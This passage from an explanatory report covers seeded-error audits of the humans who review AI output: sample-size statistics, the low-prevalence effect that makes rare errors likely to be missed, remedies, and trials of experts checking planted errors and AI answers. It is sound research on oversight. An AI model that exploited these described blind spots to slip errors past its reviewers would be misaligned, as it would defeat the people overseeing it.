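Without a calculator, the rule can be approximated as n ≈ 3 / (1 − p), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a rate close to 100%, −ln(p) is close to the miss rate, 1 − p. This gives 30, 60 and 300 instead of 29, 59 and 299. Conversely, if an overseer misses none of n seeds, her miss rate could still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and advise using it for samples larger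 than 30.

The zero-miss rule matters because perfect scores on small tests are common. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs containing seeded defects. When it could look up nine figures per brief, it caught the defects in all 25 defective drafts. By the zero-miss rule, this result shows only that its detection rate is above about 89%, so it might still miss one defect in nine.

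### Telling two overseers apart

A comparison needs more seeds than a single estimate, because chance affects both scores. Suppose a manager wants to know whether overseers with a new review screen catch 90% of errors, when those with the old screen catch 80%. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for comparing two proportions. For groups of equal size it can be written as:

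n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, p̄ is their average, and n is the number of seeds in each group. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 80% and 90%, the top of the fraction is about 1.99 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs 199 seeds.

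With only 50 seeds per group, the manager would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the improvement. She might then abandon a screen that halves missed errors. Larger differences take far fewer seeds to detect. Telling 70% from 90% takes 62 seeds per group, whereas telling 80% from 85% takes 906.

Testers can sometimes improve a comparison by using the same errors in both conditions, so that neither group gets harder ones by luck. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits clinical AI systems and the oversight of their errors, uses 150 paired events to compare two oversight conditions. The expected margin of error is still about nine percentage points in either direction.

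### Pooling overseers

Few organisations can give one person 199 seeds, so most will pool several people's results. If 20 overseers receive 30 seeds each and catch 420 of the 600, the pooled rate is 70%. The Wald formula gives a margin of error of just under four percentage points. That margin is too narrow if the tester wants to draw conclusions about overseers in general.

The formula assumes that the 600 trials are independent. But the tester learns less from 30 trials with one person than from one trial with each of 30 people, because the number of seeds a person misses depends on how careful she is. If the tester happened to recruit several careless people, giving each of them more seeds would not correct the result.

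Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if everybody has the same detection rate, and 1 if each person either catches everything or misses everything. Stevenson gives the resulting "design effect", where m is the number of seeds per person:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 seeds each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 600 trials therefore carry as much information as about 154 independent ones (600 / 3.9). The margin of error grows from just under four points to about seven.

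Even a ρ of 0.1 means the overseers differ a lot. At an average detection rate of 70%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points between people, so typical overseers would have true rates between roughly 56% and 84%.

It is usually better to recruit more people than to give each person more seeds. Sixty overseers with ten seeds each also make 600 trials, but with a ρ of 0.1 the design effect is only 1.9, so the trials are equivalent to about 316 independent ones. With 20 overseers and the same ρ, the equivalent number can never exceed 200, however many seeds each person receives. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that, in the extreme case where all the patients in a medical practice were identical, measuring more than one would have no advantage.

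The correction is needed only when the result is meant to apply to overseers who were not tested. A firm that wants to predict how new recruits or another office would do should use the wider margin. If the 20 overseers are the firm's entire staff and it only wants to know how they perform together, the differences between them do not add to the uncertainty.

Results can be clustered by seed as well as by overseer. If all 20 overseers see the same 30 errors, the test includes only 30 different errors, and a few unusually easy ones would raise everybody's score. The housing-benefit office avoids this by giving each of its 100 seeds to just one caseworker.

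The tester has to get ρ from a pilot or an earlier round. Testers should publish ρ along with the number of seeds per person, because a design effect does not carry over easily to settings with a different number of observations per group (*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*).

### The conflict with rarity

Suppose an AI system makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and the tester plants errors at the same rate. Even the modest target of 59 seeds requires 59,000 reviewed items. The pharmacist, who checks 1,000 labels a month, would need almost five years. Showing that she catches more than 99% of errors would take 299,000 labels, or about 25 years.

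At a seeding rate of 2%, she would see 59 seeded errors in 2,950 labels, less than three months' work. But she would see an error about once in 50 labels instead of once in 1,000. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the test would probably overstate her normal detection rate.

A tester therefore has to choose between a precise estimate of performance and realistic test conditions. Adding more seeds narrows the interval around the detection rate at 2%, but the detection rate at 0.1% may lie outside that interval.

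### Ways to ease the conflict

An organisation can plant errors at a realistic rate indefinitely and pool the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, proposes tracking reviewers' catch rate on seeded faults over time as a sign of their vigilance. The pharmacist would get about one seeded error a month. If she caught all 24 over two years, that would show a detection rate above 88%.

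This assumes that her detection rate is stable. Over two years, the software, its errors, her workload and her habits may all change. If she catches 95% of seeds in the first year and 75% in the second, the average of 85% is wrong for both years, and the pharmacy needs to know the second year's rate. Pooling many overseers over a shorter period reduces this problem, but then the design effect applies.

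In a sequential test, the tester can look at the results partway through and stop if they are already clear, provided the plan allows it. In the FDA's two-stage example, a blood bank tests 60 units and passes if none fail. If one fails, it tests another 71 and passes if none of those fail. If two or more of the first 60 fail, the blood bank fails.

The second stage is long because the first uses up most of the 5% risk. A process that is exactly 95% reliable has a 4.6% chance of passing the first stage. It has a further 0.4% chance of failing once and then passing the next 71, for a total of 5.0%.

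This plan passes an overseer who catches 99% of errors about 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-seed test. It uses 84 seeds on average. Weaker overseers need fewer seeds because the tester can stop at the second miss. Someone who catches only 70% of errors will usually miss a second one within the first ten seeds. The plan still assumes independent trials and a constant detection rate. It can shorten the test, but not enough to make it practical to seed errors as rarely as real ones occur.

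**Bayesian priors.** In the Bayesian approach that Lu describes, the tester represents what they already know about an overseer as a probability distribution over possible detection rates, then updates it with the test results. If this prior is a beta distribution, a common choice, the earlier knowledge acts like extra seeded errors.

With a flat prior, which treats all detection rates as equally likely, the tester needs 58 catches without a miss, instead of 59, to be 95% sure that the detection rate is above 95%. If the tester also counts 30 catches from an earlier test, 28 new ones are enough. This assumes that the earlier seeds were as hard as the new ones and that the overseer has not become less careful. If either assumption is wrong, 28 new seeds may be too few to reveal it.

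The choice between supposedly neutral priors can also affect the estimate when there are no misses. After 20 catches out of 20, the flat prior gives an expected miss rate of 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, also popular, gives 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information openly, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right for an organisation's own decisions. But a regulator may not share a company's prior, so a company trying to convince a regulator should also publish the result without a prior.

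Detection targets can vary with the severity of the error. A pharmacy could require more than 99% detection for tenfold overdoses, which takes 299 seeded errors without a miss to show, and more than 80% for misspelled names, which takes 14. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* similarly groups events for sampling by whether an AI judge rated the original error as potentially unsafe.

This assumes that the tester can rank errors by harm in advance, and it requires enough seeds in every category. If a tester divides 60 seeds equally among four types and the overseer misses none, the results show only that she catches more than about 82% of each type. The most harmful errors, which need the strictest target, are often also the rarest, and the conflict between using enough seeds and keeping them rare is then at its worst.

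Most organisations can sensibly combine a permanent programme that has a low seeding rate with a shorter test that has many seeds of the most dangerous types. The permanent programme's estimates will be imprecise for the first year or two. But if the overseer catches a much smaller share of seeds in the permanent programme than in the short test, this suggests that the short test overestimated her catch rate.

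### From detection rate to uncaught errors

A detection rate of 70% may be excellent or terrible, depending on how many errors there are to catch. The number that get through is:

Uncaught errors = outputs × prevalence × miss rate

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, 0.1% of them are wrong, and overseers miss 30% of the errors. Of the 1,000 errors, 300 go uncaught. Halving either the system's error rate or the overseers' miss rate would reduce this to 150, if overseers did not become less vigilant as errors became rarer.

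Uncertainty in the detection rate makes the estimate of uncaught errors uncertain too. If the 30% miss rate comes from a test with 20 seeds, the exact interval for the miss rate is 12% to 54%, so about 120 to 540 of 1,000 errors could go uncaught. With 50 seeds, the range is about 180 to 450. An overseer who missed none of 59 seeds could still let through up to about 50 of the 1,000.

Prevalence is uncertain too. To show that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are wrong, a checker must examine a random sample of 2,995 and find no errors, assuming she misses nothing. If she catches only 70% of errors, she needs 4,279. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to plan checks on records of AI agents at work, and concludes that ruling out very low error rates is practically impossible without an extremely large sample.

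Multiplying the worst plausible prevalence by the worst plausible miss rate exaggerates the risk, because they are unlikely to both be that bad. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three on these grounds, because combining several such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. A better method is to have a computer draw many plausible pairs of values, multiply each pair, and report the range that contains 95% of the products.

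Rechecking a sample of approved items, as the housing-benefit office does, may give an equally imprecise estimate. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI software, filtered a large set of records and had two people recheck 600 of the excluded ones. They found four that belonged in the study. From this, the study estimated that the filter had wrongly excluded 14 to 111 records in total and kept 70% to 95% of the relevant ones.

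The calculation must also include errors that nobody reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for choosing which AI decisions to audit, and defines an escaped error as one that the auditor did not review. This definition assumes that auditors catch every error they review. If the audits cover 90% of a system's 1,000 errors, 100 count as escaped. If the auditors catch only 70% of the errors they review, they miss another 270, so 370 get through in total.

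Finally, the calculation should allow for wrong corrections. The pharmacist fixed only 56% of her seeds. At that rate, 440 of the 1,000 errors would still lead to a wrong result, because 300 would be missed and another 140 would be caught but corrected wrongly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a US food-assistance programme in which an AI system flags cases for human review. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the system had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 21 when reviewers corrected all of them.

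## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

Most evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from visual search experiments, in which a person looks for a target among other objects on a screen and presses one key for "present" or another for "absent". The effect in these experiments is large, but it has several causes, and in some conditions rarity makes people flag more items instead of fewer.

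### The founding experiment

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, noted that psychologists usually put a target in half of their displays, whereas only about 0.3% of routine mammograms show a cancer. They built a simulated baggage-screening task in which people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background and learned after each answer whether it was right. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A tester who measured only the first condition would have overestimated the detection rate for rare tools, reporting 93% instead of 70%.

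People also answered "absent" much faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each correct "absent" answer slightly shortens the next search, until people give up before they would normally have found a target. In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team had people search for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one, and 46% when 2% did.

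The extra misses have three main explanations. The pharmacist may demand stronger evidence before she flags a label, stop reading sooner, or press "approve" out of habit a moment before she registers the mistake.

### A stricter criterion

Suppose wrong labels become rarer and the pharmacist becomes more reluctant to flag, so that her false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. Her d′ stays at 2.17. Since z(1%) is −2.326, her new hit rate follows from the formula for d′:

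z(hit rate) = 2.17 − 2.326 = −0.16

This gives a hit rate of about 44% on wrong labels, down from 70%. She can tell wrong labels from right ones exactly as well as before, but her c has risen from 0.56 to 1.24.

Experiments mostly fit this pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of trials with one in which targets were rarer, at 1% to 30%. People's criteria were stricter in the rarer condition by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while d′ did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger.

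The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. They also found usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Requiring stronger evidence before returning a label can be a reasonable response to rarity. If the prevalence of wrong labels falls from 2% to 0.1% and the pharmacist still treats a miss as about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion rises from 0.56 to about 1.95, and she would catch only about 20% of the wrong labels. Telling her to be more careful may achieve little, because she is already balancing the harms as she sees them. Her manager could instead reduce the burden of false alarms, for example by having somebody else deal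 with the labels she returns, or convince her that a miss is far more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Giving up the search sooner

A person cannot flag an object she never looked at, however willing she is to answer "present." *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer, and confirms that they answer "absent" sooner.

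Haste seems to explain only some of the misses on rare targets. Wolfe's 2007 team gave "speeding tickets" to people who answered too fast, but they still missed many of the rare targets. The psychologists Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected that people might have started searching later to avoid the penalty. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, made people wait for a minimum time before answering. With the wait, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones when the target stood out at a glance, like a horizontal line among vertical ones, but they still did when they had to inspect the items more closely. Waiting apparently stops hasty answers without making people search further.

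An experiment with very common targets helps distinguish between these explanations. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, put weapons in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search, and false alarms rose. People's "present" answers did not speed up, although they should have if people had merely been pressing the usual key too quickly. The rare "absent" answers became much slower.

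In a second experiment, target prevalence rose and fell in a wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" followed the wave, while d′ and the time they took to answer "present" stayed flat. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence separately changes how much evidence people need before they call an object a target and how long they search before giving up.

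The balance between the two may depend on the task. As its title indicates, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) does not attribute the effect in moving displays to giving up early. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to a further cause, drifting attention. They tracked how often attention drifted in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. An overseer whose mind has wandered may look at the whole page and take in very little.

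### Careless key presses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people miss rare targets because they respond before they have finished judging what they see. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each person saw 200 displays with a tool in half of them, 200 with a tool in 10% and 1,000 with a tool in 2%. Ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and the other ten could not.

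| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses rather than to withdraw false alarms. Participants in the first group also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them of the miss. Many of them had evidently noticed the tool just too late.

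Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves is too strong for their data. Misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people who each saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe followed this up in 2009 with realistic images of luggage. People still missed many rare weapons, even though they could correct their answers. A plausible reason for the difference is that a hammer on a white background is easy to recognise, so people who give the wrong answer have often seen it anyway, whereas they may never notice a knife half hidden behind a laptop.

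Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also shows a limitation of d′ and c. The averages for the group that could not make corrections give these values:

| Displays with a tool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.74 | 1.37 |

These values closely match a stricter criterion with constant sensitivity, although the other group's corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips of the finger. A higher c shows that people said "present" less readily, but not why. The values in the last row are also imprecise because they depend on about six false alarms in 9,800 displays without a tool.

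Slips of this kind are easy to fix. A review screen could hold each approval for a few seconds and offer an "undo" button, much as Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting airport screeners rewind the conveyor belt. The button will not help with errors the overseer never noticed.

### Trained staff and extremely rare targets

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, who might be expected to do better. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 officers who had just finished training. Over five blocks of trials, the officers missed more threats when threats were rare, as people in the laboratory had. Newly trained officers may differ from experienced ones, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled.

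The medical evidence is less consistent. Fleck and Mitroff mention a large 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected disease. They suspect this is because radiologists work more slowly, typically spending 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their own participants answered in under three seconds on average. But later studies found a prevalence effect in radiologists and in laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer, so a slower pace does not always prevent it.

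Few laboratory studies test a target prevalence below 1%, because doing so would take an enormous number of trials. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. The researchers had records of more than 20 million bag searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013).

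*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). With a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold drop in frequency, such as from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

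These figures warrant some caution because nothing bad happens to a player who misses a bomb. The game's designers also did not choose the rare items at random, so some of them may have been harder to recognise or less familiar.

Mitroff and Biggs counted how often each kind of item appeared, which differs from how often any forbidden item appeared. In their medical example, about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one particular sign of it. An AI system may similarly make mistakes in 2% of its outputs but make one dangerous kind of mistake in only one output in 10,000. An overseer used to the common mistakes may have almost no practice at noticing the dangerous one. If a tester plants 50 examples of it, the test will measure how well the overseer catches it once it is familiar.

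### When rarity makes people flag more

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 study in which David Levari and others showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. The same happened when people looked for threatening faces and when they judged whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Levari's team called this prevalence-induced concept change.

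Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to feedback. They had people judge 600 dots while being told after each one whether they were right, and another 600 without being told. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200, without any announcement. People called fewer dots blue after the drop when they got feedback, and more when they didn't. In both conditions, the criterion moved and d′ barely changed.

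Their explanation is that people try to behave consistently but can only monitor what they can see. A person who gets no feedback notices that she has been saying "no" often, wonders whether she is missing something, and says "yes" more. If she gets feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are now false alarms and says "yes" less.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found something similar in visual search. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did, and they gave up searching sooner. For another 98 people, who received no feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback after every trial increases the shift in criterion, and they cite experiments on spotting road hazards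 and cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

Overseers rarely learn whether the items they approved were right. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in such jobs. But overseers can learn in other ways that errors are rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, but told them before each set of displays how common the tools would be. Rarity still tripled the misses of those who could not correct their answers. A company that tells its reviewers that an AI system is 99.9% accurate may affect them in the same way.

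Concept change seems most likely where the definition of an error is not fixed. A dose of 10 mg is wrong if the doctor ordered 1 mg, however many wrong doses the pharmacist has seen that week. Someone who checks a chatbot's replies for rudeness has no such fixed standard, and as the chatbot improves she may start to flag replies that she would once have passed. Her detection rate for seeded errors would look high, and the change would show only in how she judged the correct items in the test.

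### Remedies

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies tested in a 2007 study by Wolfe's team. They included pairing people up, forcing them to answer more slowly, and adding a second, more common kind of target. Only one remedy raised the detection of rare targets. The researchers broke up long stretches of search, which had rare targets and no feedback, with short bursts in which half the displays contained a target and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts made people more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose too.

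The benefit of a burst continues into the search that follows it, both in the 2007 experiments and among the newly trained airport officers. It is much less clear how long the benefit would last in a working day. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment, the criterion kept shifting as prevalence rose and fell over 1,000 trials, which suggests that the effect of a burst would fade as people got used to rare targets again. An organisation that uses bursts should probably repeat them, and should measure how quickly detection declines afterwards.

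In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried scattering the extra targets instead. Their 102 participants looked for a T among L-like shapes. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. For some participants, the researchers added a burst of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. For the others, they scattered 50 "probes", all with a T, among the ordinary displays. Participants received feedback only on the added displays. Both methods improved detection of the ordinary targets by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

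Seeded errors are probes of this kind, so a programme that plants them may improve the detection rate it is supposed to measure, and the improvement could disappear when the programme ends. Becker and colleagues make the same comparison with threat image projection.

Their later experiments suggest that the improvement is narrow. When people searched for two different letters, the probes helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them most often. Eye-tracking showed that the probes drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling that letter, but people did not inspect more items or change their criterion. If the pharmacist's seeded errors are all wrong doses, she may get better at noticing wrong doses but not at noticing missing allergy warnings.

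Probes that look nothing like the real targets may not help. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had people watch a group of grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and report any disc that stayed faint for too long. The task is closer to a lifeguard's job than to checking luggage. People again did worse with rare events than with common ones. Some participants also had to report a red circle that occasionally flashed up. This added task narrowed the gap between rare and common events, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

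Several other remedies have disappointed. Becker and colleagues list a number of them:

- Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly.
- Filming people improved their detection overall, but rare targets remained as disadvantaged as before.
- Splitting each display into two halves and showing them one after the other made no difference.
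- Having two people search each display reduced the effect in one study and not in another.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

One remedy removed the low-prevalence effect completely. The researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. People then often picked the real target when there was one, but they also had to pick something in every display without a target. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. An office could still ask a caseworker to name the most doubtful draft in each batch of 20 and have a colleague recheck it in full. That would require one extra review for every 20 drafts, and the colleague would need to know that most of the chosen drafts are fine.

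Changing people's incentives can also help. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, improved performance by exaggerating how many targets people had missed. In a task with mammograms, this made people flag too much. It would also be a bad idea in a workplace, because overseers who discover that their manager has invented misses will stop believing reports of real ones.

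### From pictures to AI output

Reading an AI system's output, such as a drafted letter, resembles visual search in that the material stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts screening tasks, in which the image stays in view until the expert moves on, with older vigilance experiments, in which people waited for brief signals. Someone who supervises a self-driving car has to notice brief events, so Paavola and Moore's experiment is a better guide to that job.

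The tasks differ in other respects. A person searching for a gun knows roughly what it looks like, and if there is one, it is in the picture. The housing-benefit caseworker has to compare the draft with a lease, and if the draft leaves out a supplement, she can't see the omission by reading the draft alone. But none of the three explanations depends on pictures. A caseworker can also require more evidence before she returns a draft, open fewer of the supporting documents, or click "approve" by reflex.

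Studies of other kinds of judgement give some support for extending the results. People who check whether two photographs show the same person miss more mismatches when 10% of the pairs are mismatched than when half are. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which this happened only when people received feedback. The judgements about unethical experiments are even closer to an overseer's work, and in that task people flagged more when unethical experiments were rare. It is therefore reasonable to expect prevalence to affect people who review AI output, but testers cannot predict from the laboratory results how large the effect will be or, when overseers get no feedback, be sure of its direction.

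Correcting a test result with a laboratory figure would therefore be a mistake, for example quadrupling the miss rate because it rose from 7% to 30% in a 2005 experiment. A tester can measure the effect directly by using two seeding rates. Suppose an AI system makes very few errors of its own, and the tester plants seeds in 10% of its outputs in some weeks and in 1% in others. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 44% takes 56 seeds at each seeding rate, according to the formula for comparing two proportions. That means reviewing 560 outputs at the higher seeding rate and 5,600 at the lower one, which ten people who each review 25 outputs a day could finish in five weeks. A smaller difference would take longer to detect.

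The same overseers should work at both rates, so that differences between people do not distort the comparison. Half should start with the higher rate and half with the lower, because people may carry their criterion over from one condition to the next. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had already done the task with feedback showed no concept change when the feedback stopped.

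## Experiments with planted errors in documents, AI output and automated driving

In two medical-journal trials, experts missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in documents. Neither trial involved AI, so they provide a baseline for newer experiments in which people check the work of AI systems.

### Planted flaws in medical papers

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to detection, and a group that did not know it was in a study did not differ significantly from the others.

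In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29% to 33% of the major errors planted. Training helped only slightly.

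Both trials may understate how much the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who sees that a study assigned patients to treatments in a biased way already has enough reason to recommend rejection, and may not bother to list the other flaws. The trials also give no false-alarm rate, because no reviewer received an unaltered paper.

To measure automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, a researcher has to show people the same error with and without the automation. A high miss rate alone is not enough to show the bias. If people checked papers written by an AI system and missed 70% of the major errors, they would be doing about as well as the BMJ's reviewers did with papers written by people.

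### The effect of an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the score, and others that an AI system had. In the "harsh" version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair score was 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was right, so the fair score was 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right.

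The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one:

| Suggested score | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the final scores less fair. After adjusting for the teachers' age, experience and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they describe as a 22% larger gap. The raw averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

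When the score was too lenient, the adjusted difference was −0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. But its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have had as large an effect here as it did on harsh scores. An analysis that combined the two versions found a significant difference between them, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

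The study does not report a detection rate. A teacher who leaves the harsh score at 5 has a gap of 3 points, and one who corrects it to 8 has a gap of zero. An average gap of 1.58 points could mean that 53% of the teachers left the score alone and the rest corrected it fully. It could also mean that every teacher noticed the error and raised the score about halfway to 8. Teachers who left the score alone would need help seeing the error, while those who raised it only halfway would need the confidence to correct it fully.

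There is no false-alarm rate either, because no teacher saw a correct score.

It is unclear why the label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more able. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had given their scores, and they also reported that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5), so an organisation can't assume that overseers who say they distrust AI will correct its mistakes.

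The checklist made the task much easier than real grading, so the result is best read as a measure of deference to the label. It is weak evidence of how often teachers would spot a wrong score if they had to judge the answers themselves.

### Doing better than always agreeing

If a system is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will also be right 75% of the time. A human check improves accuracy only if the person's final answers are right more often than that.

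Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could spot a language model's wrong answers. They gave 192 people recruited online four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so that most people would not know the answers. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for as long as they liked. They knew it was usually but not always right. When the researchers put the four questions to the model beforehand, it got exactly one wrong.

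Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model had given beforehand.

The participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers. Treating the 38% as a hit rate and the 18% as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.17 for the pharmacist, so the participants could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

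Even 38% overstates how often participants caught an error by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had given the correct answer this time. In another 12, the participant had pressed the wrong button, looked the answer up elsewhere, known it already, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192 wrong answers, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer by questioning the model. A tester who lets overseers talk to a live AI system should therefore check whether the system repeated the seeded error, and not count a catch if the system corrected itself.

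Half the participants first read a language model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and they made people's probability estimates worse. A test containing only wrong answers would have overstated the benefit of the arguments.

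The prevalence of errors also affects this comparison. In some earlier experiments on AI oversight, the model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%, so even weak checking could look useful. As a system improves, always agreeing becomes harder to beat. If a system is right 99% of the time, an overseer who catches every error but wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers would make the results worse.

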